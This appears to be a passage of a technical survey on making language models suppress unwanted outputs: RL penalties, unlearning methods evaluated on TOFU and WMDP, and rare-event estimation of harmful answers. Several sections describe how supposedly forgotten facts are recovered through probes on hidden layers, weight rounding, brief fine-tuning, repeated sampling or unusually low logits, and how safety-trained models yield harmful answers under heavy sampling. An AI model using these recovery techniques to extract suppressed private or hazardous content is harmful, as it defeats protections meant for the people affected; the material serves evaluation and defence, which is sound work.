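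A method that takes less compute is to scale down the updates from problems the model already solves. Plyusov and colleagues multiply each group's update by $(1 - s)^{\gamma}$, where $s$ is the share of right answers in the group and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. A group with seven right answers out of eight then counts about a third as much as it otherwise would. With eight solutions per problem, pass@256 rose from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent and pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6. An ordinary KL penalty raised pass@256 further, to 72.0, but left pass@1 almost unchanged at 37.2.

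Peng and colleagues adjust rewards and penalties for individual tokens. For a right answer, they share a little of the reward among the model's three most likely tokens. For a wrong one, they increase the penalty only if the sampled token was the model's first choice, because the penalty then spreads probability instead of concentrating it. They do this at the fifth of positions where the model is least certain. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.4 per cent at pass@1 and 80.5 per cent at pass@256, better than GRPO on both. The method can only protect alternatives that the model already ranks near the top.

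Huo and colleagues alternate reinforcement learning with brief imitation of the model's own less likely solutions, including wrong ones. Results were mixed compared with GRPO. Pass@128 rose by ten points (three problems out of 30) on one competition in one set-up and fell by ten on another. This method would be a poor choice for suppressing harmful text, since it would train the model to repeat some of the outputs it had just learned to avoid.

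Developers can also teach a model better alternatives before penalising its wrong answers. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter model solve about 7,000 school mathematics questions in up to 64 different ways, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into parts. They fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions before GRPO. Their analysis shows that if several tokens share most of the probability, a penalty on one moves probability mainly to the others, which after this fine-tuning begin other valid approaches. On six benchmarks, pass@64 was 2 to 7 points higher than with GRPO alone.

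### When the next favourite is also bad

A mathematics checker marks every wrong answer as wrong. If penalising one wrong answer makes another more common, the model samples that answer more often, and the next updates lower its probability too. A classifier for bad behaviour usually recognises only some kinds, so penalising those may make another kind more common that the classifier misses and training therefore does not penalise.

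Suppose a chatbot answers an irritating question with an insult 50 per cent of the time, a sneer 30 per cent and a polite reply 20 per cent. The classifier detects only insults, and developers take four steps of size 1 to lower the log-probability of the insult.

| Steps | Insult | Sneer | Polite reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
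| 3 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

The insult almost disappears, but the polite reply ends up no more common than at the start. The polite reply became more common while the insult was still frequent, then fell back to its starting level as the sneer became dominant. Similarly, a paraphrase can become more likely when developers suppress a memorised text.

If the polite reply had started at 30 per cent and the sneer at 20, the same four steps would have raised the polite reply to 79 per cent. Developers can therefore sample the model before training to see what it says when it does not insult the user. If those replies are also bad, they can penalise those too or first train the model to prefer a good reply.

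## Removing memorised text from language models

Language models memorise some of their training text, and developers sometimes have to remove it. People may want their private details deleted, publishers object to copied passages, and some technical knowledge is dangerous. Researchers call this removal unlearning. The ideal result is the model that developers would get by retraining from scratch without the unwanted text. Retraining a large model costs too much, so they adjust the finished one.

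Many of the experiments use TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. TOFU is small enough that they can also train a comparison model without the data on those authors.

### Gradient ascent and when to stop

Gradient ascent minimises the average log-probability of the answers $y$ in the forget set $D_f$:

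$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_f}[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

As with gradient ascent on a single text, this loss has no minimum, and the downward pressure on the answer's probability does not weaken as the answer becomes rare. A retrained model would give the answer a modest probability, as a guess, but nothing in the loss stops training from pushing the probability below that level.

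Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested whether the unlearned model differed statistically from the retrained one, and counted the unlearning as meaningful if the test found no difference. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had to forget two authors, gradient ascent did best after six steps and then quickly got worse. With 10 or 20 authors, it never passed the test. The best stopping point varied between tasks with no visible regularity, whereas in a Hopfield network with random patterns one can at least predict when unlearning starts to destroy memories.

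### A penalty that fades

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO without the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_f}\!\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent, with each answer multiplied by a weight

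$$W = \frac{2\,r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}, \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The weight is 1 at the start and approaches zero as the answer becomes much less likely than in the reference model. With a very small $\beta$, the weight stays near 1 for a long time, so NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

To see how much the weight slows training, suppose gradient ascent lowers an answer's log-probability by 1 per unit of training time and NPO lowers it by $W$. The table gives the time each method needs when $\beta = 0.1$.

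| Fall in log-probability | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 50 | 50 | 762 |
| 100 | 100 | 110,000 |

NPO is almost as fast as gradient ascent at first, then slows nearly to a stop. It never stops completely because its loss approaches its lower limit of zero without reaching it. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, where the parameters drift away in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent and to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

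On TOFU, NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors was the only method to pass the test with 20 forgotten authors. The loss from that ordinary training, called the retain loss, is a positive phase. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both the forgetting and the model's other abilities, but a weight of 5 made the forgetting worse again. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retained examples preserve the form of an answer while the NPO penalty removes the facts.

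### The same fact in other words

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, examined the responses of unlearned models. After gradient ascent, a 1-billion-parameter Llama answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always" to the end of the response. A larger Llama did the same even when asked about general facts and authors it was meant to remember. The standard measures all fell to zero on the forgotten questions, which would normally indicate perfect forgetting.

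NPO failed less visibly. When asked which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the original model answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO cut the probability of that answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then replied, "She mainly writes in English." Li and colleagues call this spurious unlearning. This example is weak on its own, because a model that had never read about her might well guess English.

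They therefore looked at the whole forget set of 20 authors:

1. They used beam search to collect varied answers to each question from the original model.
2. They sorted these answers by probability into the top 20 per cent, the next 40 per cent and the bottom 40 per cent.
3. A judge model rated how close each group was in meaning to the answers to be forgotten.
4. During unlearning, they tracked the log-probability of each group.

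The most probable answers were also the closest in meaning to the target answer. Gradient ascent and NPO both made these answers more likely at first, as the target answer became less likely. Under gradient ascent the increase ended when the model broke down, but under NPO it lasted. The NPO model's final answers were much closer to the originals than a retrained model's answers were, so lucky guesses don't explain the similarity.

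Li and colleagues attribute this to the squeezing effect. Yet in the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, penalising one refusal also made similar refusals less likely. The two results show opposing effects. The softmax moves probability towards answers that are already likely, while shared wording and similar hidden vectors make paraphrases less likely along with the target. The first effect was stronger in these NPO runs, but that may not hold for every fact or model.

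Even without squeezing, a paraphrase can become the most likely output. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) considers an update that lowers only the target token's logit, so the other tokens keep their relative proportions. If the target's probability $p_t$ goes to zero, the runner-up's probability rises from $p_s$ to $p_s/(1-p_t)$. With 0.90 on the target and 0.08 on a synonym, the synonym ends up with 0.80. The KL-regularised optimum would redistribute probability in the same proportional way, which does not help when the runner-up states the same fact.

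### Penalising the model's own answers

The remedy of Li and colleagues is to penalise what the model would say instead. In the version they call BS-S, the model answers each forget question several times, and training penalises these answers along with the original target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-S}} = (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}(\text{target answers}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(\text{the model's own answers}).$$

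BS-S adds a negative phase that lowers the probability of answers sampled from the model. Gradient ascent and NPO instead use one fixed negative sample per question throughout training. If BS-S draws new answers during training, a paraphrase of the memorised answer that becomes more likely will appear among them, and the next updates will make it less likely. The retain loss serves as the positive phase. Nobody labels the samples, so training also suppresses a harmless reply such as "I don't know" if the model gives it to a forget question.

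The choice of samples matters because the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$ over a model's own random samples is zero, so plain gradient ascent on them would on average change nothing. Li and colleagues avoid this by drawing high-confidence answers. This over-represents outputs the model already assigns high probability, so the penalty flattens the distribution. Samples drawn once before training also work, because the model soon differs from the one that produced them.

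When the samples come from the current model, changing the weights also changes which answers the model will give next, so the exact gradient has an extra term. Li and colleagues derive this term but exclude sampling from the current model from their theory. Contrastive divergence leaves out a similar term.

A second version, BS-T, works on single tokens. It spreads the penalty over the target token and the model's $k$ most likely tokens, so a step of size 1 changes the logit of token $v$ by

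$$p_v - (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{1}[v = \text{target}] - \lambda\, q_v,$$

where $q$ is the model's distribution restricted to those $k$ tokens. If they hold nearly all the probability, $q$ is almost equal to $p$, and the change is almost exactly $(1-\lambda)(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = \text{target}])$. That is ordinary gradient ascent with a smaller step. The token version can therefore do little against squeezing unless a temperature setting makes $q$ differ from $p$. Li and colleagues do report that the target and its likely alternatives both fell steadily under BS-T, so other parts of the training may have contributed.

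The table gives their overall scores on TOFU, which combine forgetting and general usefulness. Each cell lists the scores for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and higher is better.

| Authors forgotten | NPO | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 / 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.64 / 0.65 / 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.54 / 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.61 / 0.62 |
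| 1% | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.57 / 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.59 / 0.62 |

BS-S beats NPO in all nine comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.07. A lead of 0.01 means little without knowing how much the scores vary between runs. When the model had to forget 10 per cent of the authors, the gain came mostly from the usefulness part of the score. NPO already matched the retrained model on the forgetting part (both scored 0.58 at the smallest model size), even though this part includes the probability of paraphrased answers. The better evidence that BS-S removes paraphrases is that a judge model rated its answers as less similar to the originals.

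BS-S had a clearer advantage on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. NPO and BS-S both reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 64 per cent to about the chance level of 25. Accuracy on a separate test of general knowledge fell from 58 per cent to 44 with NPO, but only to 54 with BS-S. With RMU, a method that disturbs the model's internal activations, general knowledge accuracy was 55 per cent, but accuracy on the hazardous biology questions was slightly higher than with the other two methods.

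Other methods also use text that the model generates. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) found that self-generated text worked better as material to forget than text from outside collections, as long as the sampling was neither too predictable nor too random. PURGE, a reinforcement-learning method described in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), gives a completion a reward of 1 only if it contains none of the names and phrases on a forbidden list. The list provides the labels that BS-S lacks, but a paraphrase that avoids the listed words would still get the full reward.

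### From the next-best token to random ones

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, describe a two-stage "probability seesaw". They compared the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning private details from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. After unlearning with NPO, the token that had been second became the most likely, and it could still reveal the private detail. After gradient ascent, the tokens that had been most likely had all lost their probability to apparently random ones. A Gemma model had started with nearly all its probability on one token, so there was no strong runner-up and the probability spread directly over random tokens.

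The two stages come from two separately trained models, so this comparison alone does not establish that one follows the other. Li and colleagues' curves provide evidence for that order, because under gradient ascent the probability of the likely answers rose first and collapsed later.

The softmax explains only the rise, because in a single context each further penalty on the target increases the probability of the token that replaced it as most likely. The later collapse must involve the network's shared parameters, through which penalties on hundreds of answers affect the same common words and grammatical patterns.

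Xu and colleagues avoid the seesaw by choosing which answers gain probability. They use another language model to write vague but relevant answers to many rewordings of each forget question, then train the target model on these answers in the ordinary way. When asked how fans can contact a certain person, the trained model mentions conventional electronic channels instead of the email address. The table shows how often each model had forgotten the private details and how often it still answered other questions correctly.

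| Training | Forgotten | Retained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 100% | 6% |
| NPO with retain loss | 99% | 45% |
| ReLearn | 88% | 74% |

A model trained with ReLearn forgets somewhat less but remains usable. Human raters gave its answers 4.9 out of 5 for fluency, compared with about 1 for the tested versions of gradient ascent and NPO.

Changing the number format also brought some private details back. When Xu and colleagues converted the weights from FP16 to the coarser BF16, the forgetting score fell by 18 per cent for NPO and 10 per cent for gradient ascent, while ReLearn's rose slightly. Rounding cannot add facts to a network, so the details must still have been in the weights, with small adjustments keeping them out of the answers.

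### Asking the same question many times

Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, which shows only the model's most likely answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated how much the most revealing of $k$ answers gives away:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\big],$$

where $S_i$ scores how well answer $i$ matches the forgotten fact. If the score is either 0 or 1 and a single answer leaks with probability $q$, this is $1-(1-q)^k$, the same formula as pass@k in mathematics. The table gives results on TOFU for a 1-billion-parameter Llama with unrestricted random sampling. The last column is the score on questions the model should still answer.

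| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% | 36.9% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% | 38.2% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 4.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% | 39.7% |

After NPO, the model leaks 74.5 per cent of the facts in 128 attempts, but the retrained model, which never saw them, still "leaks" 62.2 per cent because many answers are easy to guess in that many attempts. In a similar test on news articles, the question was which bus route would replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel, and the retrained model also produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples. The fair measure of what NPO left behind is therefore the difference from the retrained model, which is about 4 percentage points for one answer and 12 for 128.

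Leakage depended heavily on the sampling settings. When Reisizadeh and colleagues drew only from the most likely tokens covering 20 per cent of the probability, leakage hardly grew with more samples. With the full distribution, the sampler sometimes picked an unlikely first token of the secret, and the model then completed the rest with high confidence.

In PMC, from *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025), the model writes several answers to a forget question, a preference model selects one, and fine-tuning makes that one more likely. PMC never trains on the correct answers. The fine-tuned model leaks little, but it also answers fewer of the other questions.

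Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, which samples answers from the current model in every round and adds those that reveal the fact to the forget set. This is a negative phase with labels, and it is the most direct way to reduce probability that has moved to a paraphrase. The final test uses the same kind of score that selects the leaking answers during training, so the result may look better than it is. A model trained with RULE also gives the correct answer far less often than one that is guessing, so it does not behave like a model that never saw the text.

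### Facts left in the hidden layers

A model can stop stating a fact and still compute it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. The last layer turns the hidden vector $h$ into logits $z = Wh + b$. Suppose $Wv$ has the same value for every token, for some direction $v$. Moving $h$ along $v$ then adds the same number to every logit, and the softmax cancels it, so no amount of information stored along $v$ affects the next token. This proves that a model can suppress a fact perfectly while retaining it completely, but not that training produces such a model.

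To test real models, they trained a new output layer on the hidden vectors at each depth of the network, using 80 per cent of the forget questions for training and the rest for testing. One question was which year Paul O'Grady hosted a certain stag party. Models unlearned with three different methods gave 2004, 2001 and 2000, while the new output layers at layer 28 of the same models gave the correct answer, 2005. The same pattern appeared across most methods and all three benchmarks.

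The new layer is trained on most of the forget set, so it could learn some regularities that help it answer the remaining questions. Comparing with a retrained model would show how much this contributes, but Reisizadeh and colleagues mainly compare what the new layers extract with the unlearned model's own answers.

Further training can also bring the text back. On news articles, the original model scored 56.3 for verbatim recall, and NPO reduced this to 0.3. Fine-tuning for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten material raised it to 41.5. Some of this increase may be new learning, since the fine-tuning text comes from the forget set.

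Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained a model against such output layers, which learn to extract the facts while the model learns to make extraction harder. Verbatim recall after the same fine-tuning was 26.8, a clear improvement. On TOFU, however, leakage over 64 random samples fell only from 75.9 per cent with NPO to 73.7, so protecting against one way of recovering a fact does not necessarily protect against another.

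### Passwords that appeared only under a penalty

In all these experiments, the model learned the text before the penalty began. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, asked whether a model can learn a text from the penalty itself. For example, developers who penalise output that exploits a security hole might teach the model exactly what the hole is.

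Roger used random passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from 26 possibilities, and Pythia-160M, a small language model with 160 million parameters. The training had three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO trained it to prefer fresh random passwords to 2,560 fixed ones, again after "regular". To make the fixed passwords especially unlikely, the model had to memorise them.
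3. The model learned to write 95 per cent of the fixed passwords after the word "reverse", while the penalty after "regular" continued.

The remaining 5 per cent, 128 passwords, appeared in training only as rejected responses. After "reverse", the model nevertheless gave their tokens a probability of roughly 4.3 per cent each, about 13 per cent above the 3.8 per cent expected by chance. Over 16 tokens, this makes a typical password about seven times as likely as a random guess, which is still far too unlikely for anyone to extract it. The effect was consistent across eight runs.

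To get this effect, Roger had to freeze the second half of the network in phase 2, so that the passwords were stored in earlier layers, and use different prefixes for the penalty and the recall. The effect disappeared in some other Pythia models and when a quarter or more of the passwords were held out. The 13 per cent was measured at the best moment of phase 3, not at the end. New random passwords, measured in the same way, stayed slightly below chance, so the choice of moment does not explain the result.

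In the accompanying post, *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger distinguishes this from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. Jailbreaks usually recover abilities the model had before safety training, whereas the model learned these passwords through the penalty. The experiment shows that this can happen in an artificial setting, and Roger does not claim to know the mechanism.

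Roger also points out that someone who can see a model's logits could find a secret by looking for tokens with unusually low probability. The same method could work when unlearning goes too far. If a model assigns substantial probability to every plausible birthplace for an author except the correct one, its low probability reveals the answer.

### Moved probability and retained knowledge

These failures are of two kinds, which need different remedies. Let $F$ be the set of all answers that state a certain fact. In one kind, training moves probability from the target answer to other answers in $F$, so $p_\theta(F \mid x)$ stays high for the same question $x$. Developers can detect this by sampling answers to the forget questions and checking whether they state the fact, and correct it by adding the answers that do to the negative samples.

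The model still stores a fact if $p_\theta(F \mid x)$ is low for the forget questions but the fact returns with another prompt, different rounding or a little more training. Roger's passwords are the clearest example. The model gave them low probability after "regular" precisely because it had stored them, and more samples after "regular" would never have revealed that it had.

Even small changes in the wording of a question can affect how likely a model is to give the correct answer after unlearning. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared rewordings of the same questions after a variant of NPO. In 68 per cent of comparisons, the model assigned the correct answer a higher likelihood when the question contained a modal verb, such as "can" or "might", than when it was reworded in another way. The figure was 78 per cent before unlearning, so the difference already existed and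 the penalty did not remove it.

An energy-based model without an input defines a single distribution, so if training makes all of $F$ improbable, $F$ is rare in everything the model generates. No prompt can bring it back, so the model has no exact counterpart to this kind of retained knowledge. A language model defines a separate distribution for every prompt, and a penalty on some prompts constrains the model's output on the others only through shared parameters.

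Energy-based models offer partial counterparts to memorised text that a language model retains but no longer outputs. The hidden units of a Boltzmann machine may still respond to a pattern that the machine no longer generates, and further training may restore it quickly. A Hopfield network is a closer match because its starting state works rather like a prompt. A memory that random starts almost never reach can still be stable, in which case the network recalls it from a damaged copy. For unlearning, *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) computes an energy from a language model's internal representations and reports that it reflects what information the model retains. Developers can then measure something besides the model's answers, but users can still try prompts that the forget set did not include.

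## Searching for rare bad outputs in order to suppress them

Training against bad outputs works only while sampling still finds them. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million responses, a test with 1,000 samples has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing one. But *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, such an answer would appear about 2,500 times a day.

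A language model's bad answer to a given prompt turns up in samples as often as its probability implies, unlike a distant spurious mode that short chains never reach. The only difficulty is that this probability may be far too low for the answer to appear during testing or training.

### What 10,000 samples per request turn up

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much ordinary testing misses. They gave five models trained to refuse harmful requests 313 such requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without disguising them. They sampled 10,000 responses per request from each model. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

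| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can change which model looks safer. The larger Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did at up to about 1,000 samples per request, but to more requests than Qwen beyond that.

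Some of the harmful answers may be mistakes by the judge, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge. With 10,000 responses per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 50,000 would flag at least one for 18 per cent of requests, which would account for Olmo's whole figure. An error rate of about one in 7,400 would account for Llama's 74 per cent. The five models are also fairly small open models from 2024 and 2025, so the rates could be quite different in larger systems.

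### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Importance sampling, the same reweighting that corrects for off-policy samples, can measure a rare event with far fewer samples. Let $p$ be the model under test, $q$ a proposal distribution that produces bad outputs more often, and $h(y)$ equal to 1 if $y$ is bad and 0 otherwise. With $K$ samples from $q$, the estimate is

$$P(B) \approx \frac1K \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\, h(y_i).$$

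Suppose a bad answer has probability one in a million under $p$ and one in 100 under $q$. A thousand samples from $q$ then contain about ten bad answers, each with a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimated probability under $p$ is about one in a million.

The best proposal for estimating $P(B)$, the probability of a bad output, is $p_\theta$ restricted to bad outputs. The gradient of $\log P(B)$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$ over this same distribution, so a proposal that is good for measuring a failure is also good for suppressing it.

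Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution by adding a fixed vector to the model's hidden activations, which makes harmful answers more likely. The vector is the average activation on unsafe examples minus the average on safe ones. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they mix in the original model's probabilities or switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. Estimates from 1,000 proposal samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and 500 were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

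This comparison can't show whether the method is accurate for much rarer answers. An answer with probability one in 10,000 appears only once, on average, in 10,000 ordinary samples, and Angell and colleagues left out the requests for which ordinary sampling had found nothing.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much smaller probabilities. They changed the model's weights by gradient steps until the rare event became common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, and used the altered model as the proposal. They applied this to more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In their most easily checked tests, on whether certain tokens appear in a text, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient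 as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even counting the computation for training the proposal. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95 per cent of the estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in 10 million from one in a billion, but not to tell whether a failure rate has halved.

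### When the proposal misses part of the bad region

Importance sampling can also miss a mode. Suppose two kinds of bad answer each have probability 5 in 10 million, and the proposal produces the first kind once in 100 samples and the second once in a billion. A thousand samples then contain about ten answers of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second, so the estimate is about half of what it should be. The answers found all have the same weight, which makes the result look reliable. About once in a million runs, an answer of the second kind appears with a weight of 500, and the estimate jumps to 50 per cent. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, even though nearly every run gives an estimate that is too low.

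Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't be used to confirm that the proposal covers unobserved paths. Searching by gradient makes the problem worse, because it favours whichever bad outputs it finds first. They therefore recommend steering the proposal towards a broader condition that includes the whole bad region. For example, if the bad event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, one could steer towards any delete command. This wastes some samples on false alarms, but missing part of the bad region would ruin the estimate.

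They also compared their method with an MCMC method that makes local changes to texts. The MCMC method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, because local changes rarely lead from one isolated kind of text to another. Slow mixing is therefore a problem again when a Markov chain is used to search for a language model's rare outputs.

Liu and colleagues generate many responses in parallel without using a proposal. They pause at intervals and sort the unfinished responses into groups according to the model's internal activations. Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished responses look harmless and two look suspicious. The method then copies the suspicious ones until there are 50 and thins the others to 50. Each suspicious copy now has a weight of 0.0004 instead of 0.01, and each of the others has 0.0196, so the total weight of each group stays the same. The final estimate is the total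 weight of the bad responses. It is correct on average however the responses are sorted, but if the sorting is poor, a run can still find no bad responses and return zero.

### Training against a second model's outputs

Measuring a rare failure does not remove it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, use a proposal during training instead. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce the low-reward outputs of the first, and lowers the probability of those outputs in the first. It defines the outputs to look for by a target distribution:

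$$\sigma_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\theta(x)}.$$

This energy-based model closely resembles the KL-regularised optimum, but the sign of the reward is reversed and the current model replaces the reference. ($\beta$ multiplies the reward here, whereas it divided the reward in the earlier formula.) An output is common under $\sigma_\theta$ if it has a low reward and the model is still fairly likely to produce it.

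For example, suppose a chatbot has three possible replies.

| | Ordinary | Curt | Vile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Probability under the model | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Probability under the target, $\beta = 5$ | 85.4% | 12.7% | 1.9% |
| Probability under the target, $\beta = 10$ | 0.2% | 4.3% | 95.5% |

With $\beta = 10$, a one-in-a-million reply becomes the usual one under the target distribution, but with $\beta = 5$, most samples are still ordinary replies that don't need suppressing. Zhao and colleagues generally got the best results with $\beta$ between 5 and 30, depending on the scale of the reward.

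Since $Z_\theta(x)$ is intractable, RePULSe draws $K$ responses from the second model, $q$, and gives each one the weight

$$w_i = \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y_i)} / q(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_\theta(y_j \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y_j)} / q(y_j \mid x)}.$$

$Z_\theta(x)$ cancels, at the price of a bias that shrinks as $K$ grows. One training step then works as follows:

1. Draw several responses to a prompt from $q$ and score them with the reward model.
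2. Update $q$ to bring it closer to the target.
3. Use the weighted responses to estimate the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ over the target.
4. Draw other responses from $p_\theta$ and compute the ordinary policy gradient.
5. Move the parameters $\theta$ along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

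The first term is standard reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the extra suppression. The second average equals $\nabla_\theta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[e^{-\beta r(x,y)}]$, as one can check by differentiating. If the target contained only outputs below a reward threshold, this average would be exactly $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(B)$. As long as $q$ finds the bad outputs, RePULSe removes the factor $P(B)$ that weakens ordinary reinforcement learning's suppression of bad outputs as they become rare.

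Because that condition is essential, Zhao and colleagues train $q$ to reduce $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma_\theta \,\|\, q)$, which becomes large if $q$ gives too little probability to outputs that are common under the target. If they minimised $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \sigma_\theta)$ instead, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, $q$ could specialise in a single kind of bad output. But the training signal for $q$ comes from its own weighted samples, so a kind of bad output that $q$ never produces contributes nothing, just as in the estimate with two kinds of bad answer.

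The loss they chose for $q$ has a positive and a negative phase of its own. The negative phase averages to zero, so leaving it out should make no difference in theory, yet a loss without it did worse in the larger experiments. When all the responses drawn for a prompt are the same, the two phases cancel, but the loss without the negative phase still raises the probability of that response, and $q$ could get stuck on it.

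Zhao and colleagues also tried applying the policy gradient to samples from the target, with the average reward of those samples as the baseline, but this failed. Nearly all the samples were bad, so the update raised the probability of the less bad ones, and the model quickly learned to produce them. Plain gradient ascent lowers the probability of all the samples. They also preferred gradient ascent to the unlikelihood loss, because that loss barely lowers the probability of tokens that are already improbable.

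### Where ordinary reinforcement learning stalls

In the first experiment, DistilGPT2, a small early language model, continued the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. With only two tokens, they could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly by going through every possible first token, instead of estimating this rare event's probability from samples.

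REINFORCE and PPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, reduced that probability quickly at first, but it then plateaued, as one would expect from the factor $P(B)$. Under RePULSe the probability kept falling and ended much lower, while the average reward was almost the same for all methods.

Training did not use the list of bad words, so this result does not depend on the classifier's judgement. But near the end of training, the model typically completed the sentence with "member member" or "contributor contributor". Zhao and colleagues attribute the repetition to a quirk of the classifier and to the lack of a penalty for drifting from the original model. With a strong KL penalty, the outputs became varied again, for example "world leader" and "college professor".

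RePULSe would seem prone to the squeezing effect, since it pushes down at nearly full strength on outputs that are already improbable. In these runs, the reward term may have limited the effect by lowering the probability of other bad outputs that the push had made more likely. The target also changes with the current model, so a bad output that becomes more likely makes up a larger share of later samples. In limited tests, a target based on the original model did worse.

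### Larger models and the cost in average reward

The next tests used a model with 135 million parameters that wrote up to 20 tokens and one with a billion parameters that wrote up to 100. Both trained on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to provoke bad answers. Here an output counted as bad if the reward model scored it below −5 on a scale from about −7 to 7, or below −7 on a scale from about −10 to 10.

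All methods included a KL penalty, so once training has reached the optimum, making bad outputs still rarer must lower the average return (the reward minus the penalty). A fair comparison therefore measures how much return each method gives up for a given reduction in bad outputs. On prompts held out from training, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off with both models, though with the smaller one only at low rates of bad output. The best values of $\alpha$ were usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values lowered the return too much, and smaller ones did too little to reduce bad outputs.

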